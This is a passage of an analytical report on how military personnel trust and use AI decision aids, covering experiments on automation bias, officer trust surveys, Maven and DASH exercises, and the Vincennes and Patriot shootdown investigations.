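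The same gap doesn't establish algorithm aversion either. That term applies only if the software is at least as good as the people it is compared with. Without evidence that it is, participants could reasonably prefer the human, since an intelligence officer can answer questions and may lose their career over a bad recommendation. Participants may also have thought that a colleague would already have rejected the weakest cases.

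To measure either error, researchers need to know whether each recommendation is right and what participants would have decided without it. The West Point experiment met both conditions in its easier rounds, but its task carried no moral weight. Meeting them in a task that does would be awkward, since experts would have to agree beforehand on which imaginary strikes were justified. A test could at least include strikes on targets that the supplied evidence plainly shows to be wrong.

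Wariness about each recommendation may also do little to limit the total number of strikes. Shereshevsky illustrates the difference in pace with a hypothetical traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. If officers approved 90% of the traditional process's targets but only 10% of the AI system's, the yearly total would be 90 strikes under the traditional process and more than 1,800 under the AI system. Shereshevsky considers this growth in the supply of lawful targets a deeper danger than deference, but that part of the argument is based on legal theory, not on the experiments.

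### When more detail closes the gap

According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the basis for a recommendation, reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Lower aversion is an improvement if participants had been refusing good recommendations because they could not see the evidence, but it could do harm if their caution had been protecting them from bad ones. A smaller gap between approval of the software and of the human officers is consistent with either possibility.

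In the civilian experiments, explanations helped when people could check the reasoning, but otherwise mostly made them more confident. Source data for a strike could have either effect. An officer with enough time and access to the originals can verify an intercepted call or a dated photograph. Three lines of text saying that sources support the recommendation make the analysis seem thorough but give the officer very little to check.

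In a controlled study described in a National Intelligence University monograph (2023), experienced professionals working with AI agents were more accurate when the agent's recommendations were more explainable. But people who rated themselves as experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Self-described non-experts were more likely to accept recommendations when the agent varied how it presented them, although the presentation had no bearing on whether the recommendations were correct. An explanation can therefore improve experts' decisions without making them like the system, and designers who judge explanations by how much users trust them may choose the wrong ones.

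### Labels in a shooting simulation

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in Australia tested how advice affects the decision to fire. Their paper, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describes a simulation in which 81 cadets and trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy controlled a remote weapon with a computer mouse. They were protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission in an area where civilians also carried weapons, and could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each participant watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared carrying a firearm, a camera or a phone.

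Some clips had boxes and labels, correct or incorrect, like those of a commercial object-recognition system, and others had none. The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. What the stranger was carrying mattered a great deal in most versions of the clips, and the stranger's gender did too in one series.

Correct labels did not detectably prevent mistakes, although the published coefficients suggest that there were many to prevent. If the model is an ordinary logistic one, participants in the first series, at the higher of two video resolutions, decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera. Most of the time, then, they shot a person holding a camera.

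The estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of labels. For a correct label in that series, the coefficient was 0.00 with a standard error of 0.21, so the data are compatible with a true value of about 0.4 in either direction. An effect of that size could have raised the share of correct decisions about the camera from 29% to 38% or lowered it to 22%, and either change would matter in a real operation.

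Dobos and colleagues offer two plausible explanations. They had warned participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them, and people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool. The experiment's design provides two more. Correct and incorrect labels were equally common, so participants who learned to ignore them were at no disadvantage. The labels also named objects, whereas the order to fire depended on intent, and a correct "rifle" label is weak evidence of intent in a place where civilians carry rifles.

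The labels carried no confidence scores. Scores could conceivably have helped participants tell good labels from bad, but only if the good labels had scored higher. Participants might also have ignored the scores during a 20-second clip.

### Telling people how reliable an aid is

Older research studied something closer to a real confidence score. To prevent soldiers from shooting their own side, engineers designed a rifle-mounted device that sends a signal to a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. A reply identifies the target as a friend, but without one the target is "unknown", because it may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

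How a soldier should treat an "unknown" depends on how often transponders fail. Suppose a soldier meets 100 enemies and 100 friends, and a quarter of the friends' transponders have failed. The device returns "unknown" for all the enemies and for 25 friends, so 80% of the unknowns are enemies. If half the friends' transponders have failed, 67% of the unknowns are enemies.

*Signal detection theory*, the standard mathematics for such choices, turns this into a rule about how much visual evidence to demand. Let *L* be how many times likelier the sight in front of the soldier is if the target is an enemy than if it is a friend. With *B* as the benefit of a correct shot and *C* as the cost of a wrong one, the soldier should fire only if

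*L* > (*C*/*B*) × (friends among the unknowns ÷ enemies among the unknowns).

If *C* is nine times *B*, the soldier needs an *L* above 2.25 to fire when a quarter of transponders have failed, and above 4.5 when half have. The soldier should therefore demand stronger evidence before firing when the device is less reliable. Researchers can use a person's hits and mistakes to estimate how much evidence they demanded, called *response bias*, and check whether it changes with the device's reliability as it should.

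*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarised a project on combat identification by Canada's defence research agency at the project's close. In one Canadian experiment, 24 people shot at targets in a simulator with the help of a combat identification device. The device's reliability varied, and the researchers told half the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their response bias to its reliability more appropriately than the others did. In a later experiment, the researchers showed the device's reliability on the display. People relied on the device more appropriately when one symbol combined the target's identity with the reliability than when the two appeared separately.

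This is the most direct evidence that a reliability figure can improve a decision to shoot, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew the true reliability because they had set it, and the signal was simple, with one main way of failing. Trained infantry might not adjust as well under fire. An army would also have to know its own system's failure rate, which will change with battery life, weather and how many allied soldiers wear compatible equipment.

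People may not work out a system's reliability for themselves if they aren't given a figure for it. In an American experiment, researchers randomly assigned 22 operators of unmanned aircraft to a simulated target-identification system with either high or low reliability. The researchers intended the difference to change how much the operators trusted the system, but it did not reliably do so. With about 11 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The result still suggests that trained operators don't automatically notice how good their software is, which would matter in units where nobody tells them the outcomes.

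### Why the results differ

Differences in what participants could check explain much of the apparent conflict between these results. The Australians watched the stranger themselves, and the cadets could compare a wing with a guide. Both groups had evidence that did not depend on the AI, and mostly used it. Soldiers who received an "unknown" signal often couldn't tell friend from enemy by sight, so information about the device was useful to them. The Israeli participants couldn't observe the target and had to judge a recommendation by its source until the researchers supplied more detail. Commanders are usually in the same position as the Israeli participants, so tasks that people can do with their own eyes will tend to understate how much commanders depend on what the system and their staff provide.

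Whether the stakes favour caution or action depends on the task. In the Israeli experiments, participants who had doubts could refuse the strike, which was less likely to kill civilians than approving it. The low approval of the software's recommendations may partly reflect a rule of refusing when in doubt. By contrast, an air-defence crew that holds fire against a real attacker may be killed. The West Point survey used a task of this type without the danger, which removed any pressure to fire first. Caution about bombing a building is therefore not evidence of caution about firing at an aircraft two minutes away.

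Two of the experiments put participants under mild time pressure. Seven seconds is a short time to compare wing tips, but cadets took a median of only 12 minutes to complete the whole survey. Nobody was tired, frightened or responsible for several other tasks. Automation bias is partly a failure to keep checking the system's advice, and a 12-minute survey leaves little time for people to stop checking.

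Soldiers also have less reason to stop checking advice that is often wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with systems that were constantly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. Both the West Point advice and the Australian labels were wrong about half the time, which is too often for a detector to be used in the field. The experiments may therefore have tested soldiers with the kind of system least likely to cause misplaced trust, and a detector that is right 98% of the time could produce more of it in the same cadets.

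The samples also limit the findings. The participants from West Point and the Australian academy were at the start of their careers, and most were in their early twenties. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call for similar tests of non-commissioned officers, other branches and mid-career officers. Experience could make these groups harder to mislead, because they know what a real column of vehicles looks like, or easier to mislead, if they have stopped questioning equipment that has been reliable for years.

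All the participants also seem to have decided alone. In a headquarters, a procedure may require staff to act on anything above a threshold, and a junior officer who rejects a recommendation may have to explain why to a colonel. The West Point researchers point out that if procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation and would occur even among people with no automation bias. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. Such a test could also follow two sets of confidence scores, one well calibrated and one inflated, from analyst to commander. It could record who saw the number at each step, who changed it into words and whether the final decision was right.

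## What officers say, and what exercises show

Most participants in the military experiments were early in their careers. The US Army and Naval War Colleges teach much more senior officers, many with decades of service, from whom the armed forces pick future generals and admirals. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, now an assistant professor at the Army War College, asked nearly 100 of these officers how far they would trust various AI systems. Their answers are useful evidence of what senior officers want from such systems, but the systems they rated were hypothetical.

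### How war college officers rated AI

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a *conjoint experiment*, a survey that varies many features of a description at once. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against a peer adversary. Nine features changed at random:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
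- precision
- how much control a human kept
- how many civilians died
- how many friendly soldiers the technology saved
- how much it contributed to the mission
- who regulated it
- which other country had adopted it

The officers rated their trust in each system from 1 to 5. Each officer gave nine ratings, which produced more than 800 observations, according to *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), which appears to describe the same survey. Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and estimated how much each feature changed them. The last column of the table converts the main effects back to the 1-to-5 scale.

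| Feature | Compared with | Effect, 0–1 scale | Effect, 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a human | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Intelligence collection | Strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 | +0.2 |

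Civilian deaths mattered far more to the officers than any other factor. They preferred regulated systems, but it made little difference whether the rules were international or American. The average rating was 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under American ones, a gap well within chance. The officers trusted systems that shared control with a person more than fully autonomous or manually operated ones. Neither the platform nor which other countries used it had a clear effect.

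The officers in Lushenko's *Trust but verify* seem mildly trusting of such machines, with conditions, rather than sceptical, although Lushenko concludes that they question the merits of working with them. Their average ratings are mostly above neutral, which is 0.5 on the rescaled range. Even fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59. Among the averages that Lushenko discusses, only the one for the highest level of civilian deaths, 0.47, was below neutral. Some officers were certainly sceptical. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," before conceding that it was a big part of the future.

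No description included a confidence score for a particular output. The closest measure was precision, and one officer wanted "above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems with no human to hold accountable. Under the decision rule given earlier, requiring 95% of proposed strikes to be correct makes sense if a wrong strike does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Overall accuracy is a different measure. The hypothetical launcher detector was more than 95% accurate in Region A, so it would meet a requirement for "95% accuracy" even though most of its flags there were wrong.

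### Why stated trust is not behaviour

The descriptions included facts that a commander would learn only afterwards, such as how many civilians had died, so the ratings partly measure approval of the outcome. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But a weapon that killed hundreds of civilians every time would be reliable and would still get a low rating.

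It is also unclear how much the answers apply to advice given in a headquarters. The 2026 article presents them as evidence about strategic decisions, while *Trust but verify* presents them as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield. The scenario fits the battlefield better. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably use similar criteria at every level of war, and suggests that anyone who disagrees could repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. Repeating it would be worthwhile, because an officer could trust AI to relay radio messages but distrust its advice on whether to escalate.

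Even a perfectly chosen scenario would measure only what officers say. In the civilian experiments, people's stated trust often did not match how well they used the advice. Confidence levels helped people choose meals without raising their trust in the AI, while people solving visual puzzles trusted probabilities that did not reliably help them.

Officers have further reasons to say one thing and do another. They know that their profession officially favours human control and obedience to the law, and giving the approved answer in a survey has no consequences for them. A conjoint design changes many features at once, which makes the approved answer less obvious but probably doesn't hide it completely. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Officers may also adopt a system because their superiors and colleagues use it, whatever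 they privately think of it. When Lushenko showed them the same scenario before and after the other nine, their answers agreed 87% of the time, so they weren't answering at random, but consistency over a few minutes is poor evidence of how someone will act in a war.

A month later, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. They expressed more trust than the senior officers and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission. The West Point cadets, who received advice, seldom followed it when it was wrong. The two groups of cadets did different tasks, so the results don't conflict, but someone who had read only the survey would probably have expected the West Point cadets to defer more.

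Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. Lushenko cites Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, as showing that senior British officers weigh similar factors when they consider AI. But the study is about human augmentation, which means using science or technology to raise physical or mental performance beyond normal human limits. Miron and colleagues ran nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving personnel on ethical principles such as necessity, privacy and informed consent. Those answers are weak evidence of how a senior British officer would treat a confidence score.

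The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) draws on interviews with British defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI. It identifies problems involving the technology's limits, legal accountability and the role of private companies, and predicts that AI will change how command posts work and how soldiers see their profession. Interviews can reveal problems that a survey designer had not thought of, but they can't establish how often commanders misjudge a system's output.

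### Pfaff on uncertain outputs

Anthony Pfaff, a retired colonel who directs the Army War College Press, spent four years observing the 18th Airborne Corps as it experimented with AI for targeting. His monograph, *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), combines those observations with army doctrine, cognitive science and the philosophy of knowledge. Pfaff did not measure how often commanders accepted an output or whether they were right to, and several of his examples are invented. The monograph is therefore better evidence of how an informed observer thinks headquarters should work than of how well they actually work.

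In Pfaff's account, staff who use AI do less to assemble a picture of the battlefield and more to test what it means and decide how much risk to accept. In the opening example, a model flags a group of armoured vehicles as oddly spaced, too far apart for a defence but too irregular for an attack. The soldiers suggest that the formation is either a feint or protection for something valuable nearby, such as air defences. The uncertain output is useful here because it prompts them to search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation, and the model updates its assessment as evidence arrives. Pfaff calls this *abduction*, reasoning from a surprising observation to a plausible explanation that still needs testing.

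Staff can't check every output in the same way. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, such as what an enemy intends. Identifying a tank is a puzzle, so staff can check the image and use the detector's record to decide whether to trust it. A plan is harder to check, even afterwards, because one that failed may have been the best available. Pfaff writes that trust in such outputs rests almost entirely on how well they match human experience. This is worrying, because an officer who is wrong about the enemy's plan will find an output based on the same mistake especially convincing.

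A fluent answer can also hide how a system reached it. Pfaff says that Scale Donovan, a language-model product sold for military planning, lacks the tools to calculate with terrain and movement rates, so its answers about them are guesses. Developers can fix this by connecting a model to mapping software, but until they do, a guess that a battalion needs six hours to reach a bridge may look exactly like a calculation.

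Pfaff's advice is to judge the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures by how well it fits the conditions in which it has to work. Much of this is practical:

- Displays should show uncertainty, for example as a range or a probability distribution, without overwhelming the user.
- Developers should measure how often a model receives data unlike the data it learned from.
- Staff should score several competing explanations by how well each accounts for the evidence, including the explanation that nothing unusual is happening.
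- Designers should mark the points at which a person has to decide.
- Staff should repeat these assessments after each cycle of decisions and look for trends.

For software that looks for anomalies, Pfaff suggests the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that the software flags). The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

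The launcher detector has a recall of 90% everywhere. Its precision is 98% on the test set, where half the vehicles are launchers, and 31% in Region A, where launchers are rare. Its F1 score is therefore 94% on the test set and 46% in Region A, even though the software is the same. An army that uses the F1 score should calculate it under field conditions. It should also choose its threshold without relying on that score, because F1 gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed launcher, whatever harm each would cause.

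Another of Pfaff's proposed standards, *cognitive resonance*, could make overconfidence worse. He quotes a definition of it as the degree to which a system's recommendations correspond to the decision-maker's "evolving preferences and expectations", scored from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (perfect alignment). A system that scored 1 would recommend only what commanders already expected. Many of the officials in the NATO survey needed a reliable source that disagreed with them. Pfaff himself warns that judging outputs by experience reinforces bias, and he wants staff to question the machine. It would be better to measure whether officers can understand a recommendation than whether it matches their preferences.

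The monograph also contains an older, more useful set of criteria. Researchers who studied an earlier command system listed eight qualities of a good decision, including correctness, timeliness and the decision-maker's confidence. An army that recorded confidence and correctness for each decision could check its commanders' calibration, much as Mandel and Barnes did for the Canadian analysts. For decisions about mysteries, people would first have to agree on what counts as correct.

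### Responsibility and conversation in a headquarters

Commanders may have incentives both to follow a system's recommendation and to avoid using the system at all. Michael Hay, an army research psychologist, writes for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, that a commander who follows their own judgement and is wrong may look negligent, while one who follows the software can say that they used the most advanced tool available. According to Pfaff, however, commanders may avoid systems they can't fully understand if the army holds them responsible for what they should have known about those systems. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on what happens to the first few officers whose decisions go wrong, and a survey of trust would be unlikely to show which it is.

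Software can also change how a team talks. Hay describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues and others used paper. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked less before acting. If staff officers behave the same way, they could challenge each other less, and that kind of challenge probably helped the Canadian analysts.

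Hay argues that nobody yet knows how automation bias will appear in army units under the stress of combat. Hay proposes controlled experiments during realistic training that vary fatigue and pace, and compare how soldiers respond to confidence scores, ranked lists and colour codes. Published results from exercises have instead mostly concerned how much work a headquarters can get through.

### Maven in exercises

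The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts find objects in drone video, which was arriving faster than they could watch it. Google worked on the project but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employee protests. The software later grew into Maven Smart System. The 18th Airborne Corps started testing it in 2020 in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, long before American forces used it in the war with Iran.

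The best-known result is Probasco's comparison of the corps' roughly 20 people with the targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Pfaff repeats the comparison but says only that the earlier work took "significantly more people". On Probasco's figures, each person in the corps did about a hundred times as much as each person in the Iraq cell. But the corps was in an exercise, while the Iraq cell had to deal with a real enemy and real civilians. The comparison also measures only output and staffing, not how many of the targets proposed in the exercises were genuine. Exercises are a good place to check this because the organisers know where every vehicle is.

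In February 2024 the journalist Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that people in the corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's figure could fall below 30%. These numbers are nearly three years old and computer vision has improved a great deal since, so they are a poor guide to the current system. They measure only judgements that an object is a tank, and they don't include false alarms. They also don't show whether Maven became less confident in the snow or stayed overconfident, as the satellite-image classifiers did under cloud.

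How a headquarters combines Maven with its analysts matters as much as either percentage. Suppose a set of images shows 100 tanks and Maven finds 60. If analysts check only the objects Maven has marked, recognise 84% of those tanks, and make mistakes unrelated to Maven's, they will identify about 50. Analysts searching every image themselves would find 84. If Maven and the analysts both searched every image, and either could propose a target, they would find about 94 tanks between them, but would also produce both sets of false alarms. Analysts rarely have time to search everything, though. If they could search only half the images unaided, they would find about 42 tanks, so checking Maven's marks would be the better choice.

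Manson also reported that one officer estimated being able to sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That works out to 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.

The extra speed is worth having only if enough of the approvals are right. Suppose again that a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. If 95% of the 30 slower approvals are right, the hour's net gain is worth 15 correct strikes. The 80 faster approvals do better only if at least 92% of them are right. At 85%, they include 12 mistakes, and the net harm equals the benefit of 40 correct strikes. A drop from 95% to 85% would be hard to notice at 45 seconds per target, and a count of targets per hour would not reveal it.

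The army's newer command-and-control programme has the same gap in its reporting. Pfaff describes its Ivy Sting exercises as growing from one networked firing system and one command node to three firing systems and six nodes. Connecting them is necessary, but these counts don't show whether the people at those nodes made better decisions.

### Human and machine plans in the DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, worked on tactical problems with and without software that proposed courses of action. That September, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told reporters that in one experiment the people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the AI produced ten in about eight seconds. He added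 that the AI's plans were not necessarily all viable.

The Air Force later published much better results from another experiment. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software was up to 90% faster, and 97% of the plans from the best system met the same standard. These results counter the objection that machines merely produce bad plans quickly.

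The size of the advantage is less certain, because the Air Force compared the best of several systems with people in general. The best human team presumably did better than 48%, and the leading system may have been partly lucky in the problems it received. A fairer test would give that system new problems and compare it with experienced teams.

DASH went further than the published Maven comparisons by scoring the quality of whole plans. But a viable plan only has to be workable, a much lower standard than being the best choice, and the scores don't measure how well a commander chooses among the plans. If 97% of machine plans are viable and their faults are independent, a set of ten has about a 26% chance of including at least one that isn't. Checking all ten at two minutes each would take 20 minutes, longer than the people in the earlier experiment needed to write three plans of their own.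 A confidence score on each plan could shorten the search, but only if the unworkable plan had a low score.

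## Accident investigations: the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

The people in DASH and Scarlet Dragon knew they would not be attacked. Three shootdowns show how crews used comparable systems when they believed an attack was minutes or seconds away. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries, which launch missiles from the ground to destroy aircraft and incoming missiles, shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three people in total.

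### What Aegis recorded and what the captain heard

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines a long-range radar with computers, displays and missiles. On the morning of 3 July the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, the ship hit the airliner with two missiles. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes and found that Aegis had tracked the aircraft accurately throughout.

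The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake the year before, killing 37 sailors. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence staff had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Standing orders required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so Flight 655 was given that label almost as soon as it took off. The label was a precaution rather than an estimate of how likely an attack was, since there were more than 1,000 commercial flights a week in the Gulf area.

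The next label was wrong. In the system called *identification friend or foe* (IFF), an aircraft's transponder answers a radio query with a code. The airliner sent the same code for the whole flight, in a mode that any aircraft can use. But an operator who had selected it on a console also briefly saw a military code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s. The query area did not follow the selected aircraft, so for almost 90 seconds the instrument kept querying the space around the airport while the airliner flew away. Unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

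The operator reported a "possible F-14" over the ship's internal circuit. Within about a minute, a colleague had tagged the aircraft "F-14" on the large screen and the captain's main adviser on air defence had reported an inbound F-14 to the task force commander, both without the word "possible". The commander could not check the report without a usable data link. Another officer stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand in acknowledgement, but nobody else in the room challenged the F-14 label.

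| | Recorded by Aegis near the time of firing | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,400 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | One code, in a mode any aircraft can use | Also a military code linked to F-14s |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, over 3 miles from its centre | Veering into an attack position |

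The altitude reports were correct until the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. Then a petty officer began to report, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending. The air-defence adviser had the correct figure on a console in front of him but passed on the report without looking. He later told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. Rogers was watching the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and a hard turn to bring the other to bear had thrown books and equipment off the desks. Rogers made his decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the aircraft.

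Navy medical specialists suggested *scenario fulfilment*, in which people convinced of what is happening unconsciously distort evidence that doesn't fit. That is plausible, but nobody could test it afterwards. The investigators also offered a simpler explanation. An aircraft's range falls as it approaches, and the petty officer or his listeners may have mistaken the falling range for altitude.

Another possibility is that someone in the crew used an out-of-date track number and read out figures for the wrong aircraft. According to the timeline, Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then changed this to 4131 to match another ship's track. About three minutes later, a British ship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Someone on the Vincennes selected that aircraft for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew reported for the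 airliner. The investigators ruled out two tracks sharing one number on the data link, but that doesn't exclude a person using the old number.

The crew's memories can't settle the matter. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner was at that altitude about half a minute after the missiles hit, as it was falling. The ship's report later that day repeated the crew's mistaken account, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially told the public that the plane had been diving outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

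### Was the display to blame?

When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that investigators had blamed the crew. The official report largely supports this. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, judged that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude. It appeared only on a small readout at each console, which he habitually left to his operators. A single altitude figure doesn't show whether an aircraft is climbing, so the viewer has to remember the previous one, which is hard during a gun battle. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. A second design weakness, the query area's failure to follow the selected aircraft, probably produced the F-14 label.

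A 1992 thesis, whose abstract appears in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988*, attributes the Vincennes shootdown to the organisation and its circumstances instead of stress. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. On the Vincennes, the system's design seems to have made the errors easier but not inevitable, since the adviser needed only a glance to catch the last one. A better large screen might not have helped Rogers, because he had set his to show the gunboats.

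The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crowe thought it probably had not settled the decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and because without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "assumed hostile". General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last false report "may have been pivotal". Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile. Crowe's argument is a reasonable defence of the captain, but it makes the standing order look worse because, if he was right, correct information about type and altitude would probably not have saved the aircraft.

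Nobody recorded how sure Rogers was. As a rough guide, suppose a real attack would have killed 37 sailors, as on the Stark, and a mistake would kill 290 passengers. If every life counts equally, then under the decision rule given earlier, the captain should fire only if he is at least 89% sure he is under attack. The threshold would be far lower if he expected an attack to destroy the whole ship.

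### The Tornado

In 2003 the Patriot batteries' main task was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In the early hours of 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they launched a missile at the aircraft.

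The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributing causes. The Patriot software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a jet coming in to land met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

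The missing reply was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the main encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises. As with the rifle-mounted device in the Canadian experiments, a crew had to know how often the equipment failed before it could judge how much a missing reply meant.

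Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles during the war, according to a British press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. If so, every anti-radiation symbol on a Patriot screen was a false alarm. The crew couldn't have known that, but the British inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower, to match the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm. According to the British inquiry, if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting would have meant ignoring their training, and would have been very dangerous if the missile had been real. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators decided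 the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any missile was launched. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes their solution in *Patriot Wars* (2017). They left the software in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so the software could not launch missiles.

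On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, which the director had either forgotten or never known, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

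Accounts of the original error differ. Hawley attributes it to a false track caused by electromagnetic interference between radars. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command's inquiry found that two batteries had mistaken the jet itself for a missile, and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. The difference affects the remedy, because software that better distinguishes jets from missiles would help only if the track came from a real jet.

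Hawley writes that the army had trusted the system "in a naïve manner" and had not prepared its crews to supervise it. Automatic mode gave them few chances to influence an engagement. He had warned colleagues about this in 1992, so he has some stake in being right, but the Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion. It described the system's largely automatic operation as designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft.

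Some operators were less trusting. In another account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a reporter who was with a Patriot battery says operators saw false missile tracks and wondered whether they were real. Such doubt is of little use to an operator who has a minute to decide and no other source to consult.

Hawley reports that an army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, which Hawley considered unfair and a product of hindsight. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

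### Opposite errors with a common feature

The Tornado's destruction fits the definition of automation bias, although the bias was largely the army's, since the army had trained the crew to act as they did. The Vincennes case is harder to classify. The ship's crew acted against correct data from Aegis, but they believed they were following that data, and the F-14 label had come from one of the ship's own instruments. This was not algorithm aversion, because nobody had decided that Aegis was unreliable.

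In both cases, the people deciding whether to fire received a category with no indication of how strong the evidence was. Rogers heard "F-14", a label based on a momentary code that Aegis never recorded for that aircraft. The Patriot crew saw a missile symbol based on a loose match and a missing reply.

A confidence score might not have saved the Tornado, because the aircraft met all the software's criteria and a score based on that match would have been high. A useful score would also have needed to account for how many friendly aircraft were in the air and how few anti-radiation missiles anyone had seen. On the Vincennes, displaying "F-14, 30%" on the large screen might have kept the operator's doubt visible, but the false altitude reports were spoken, and software can't attach a score to spoken reports.

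### How often does this happen?

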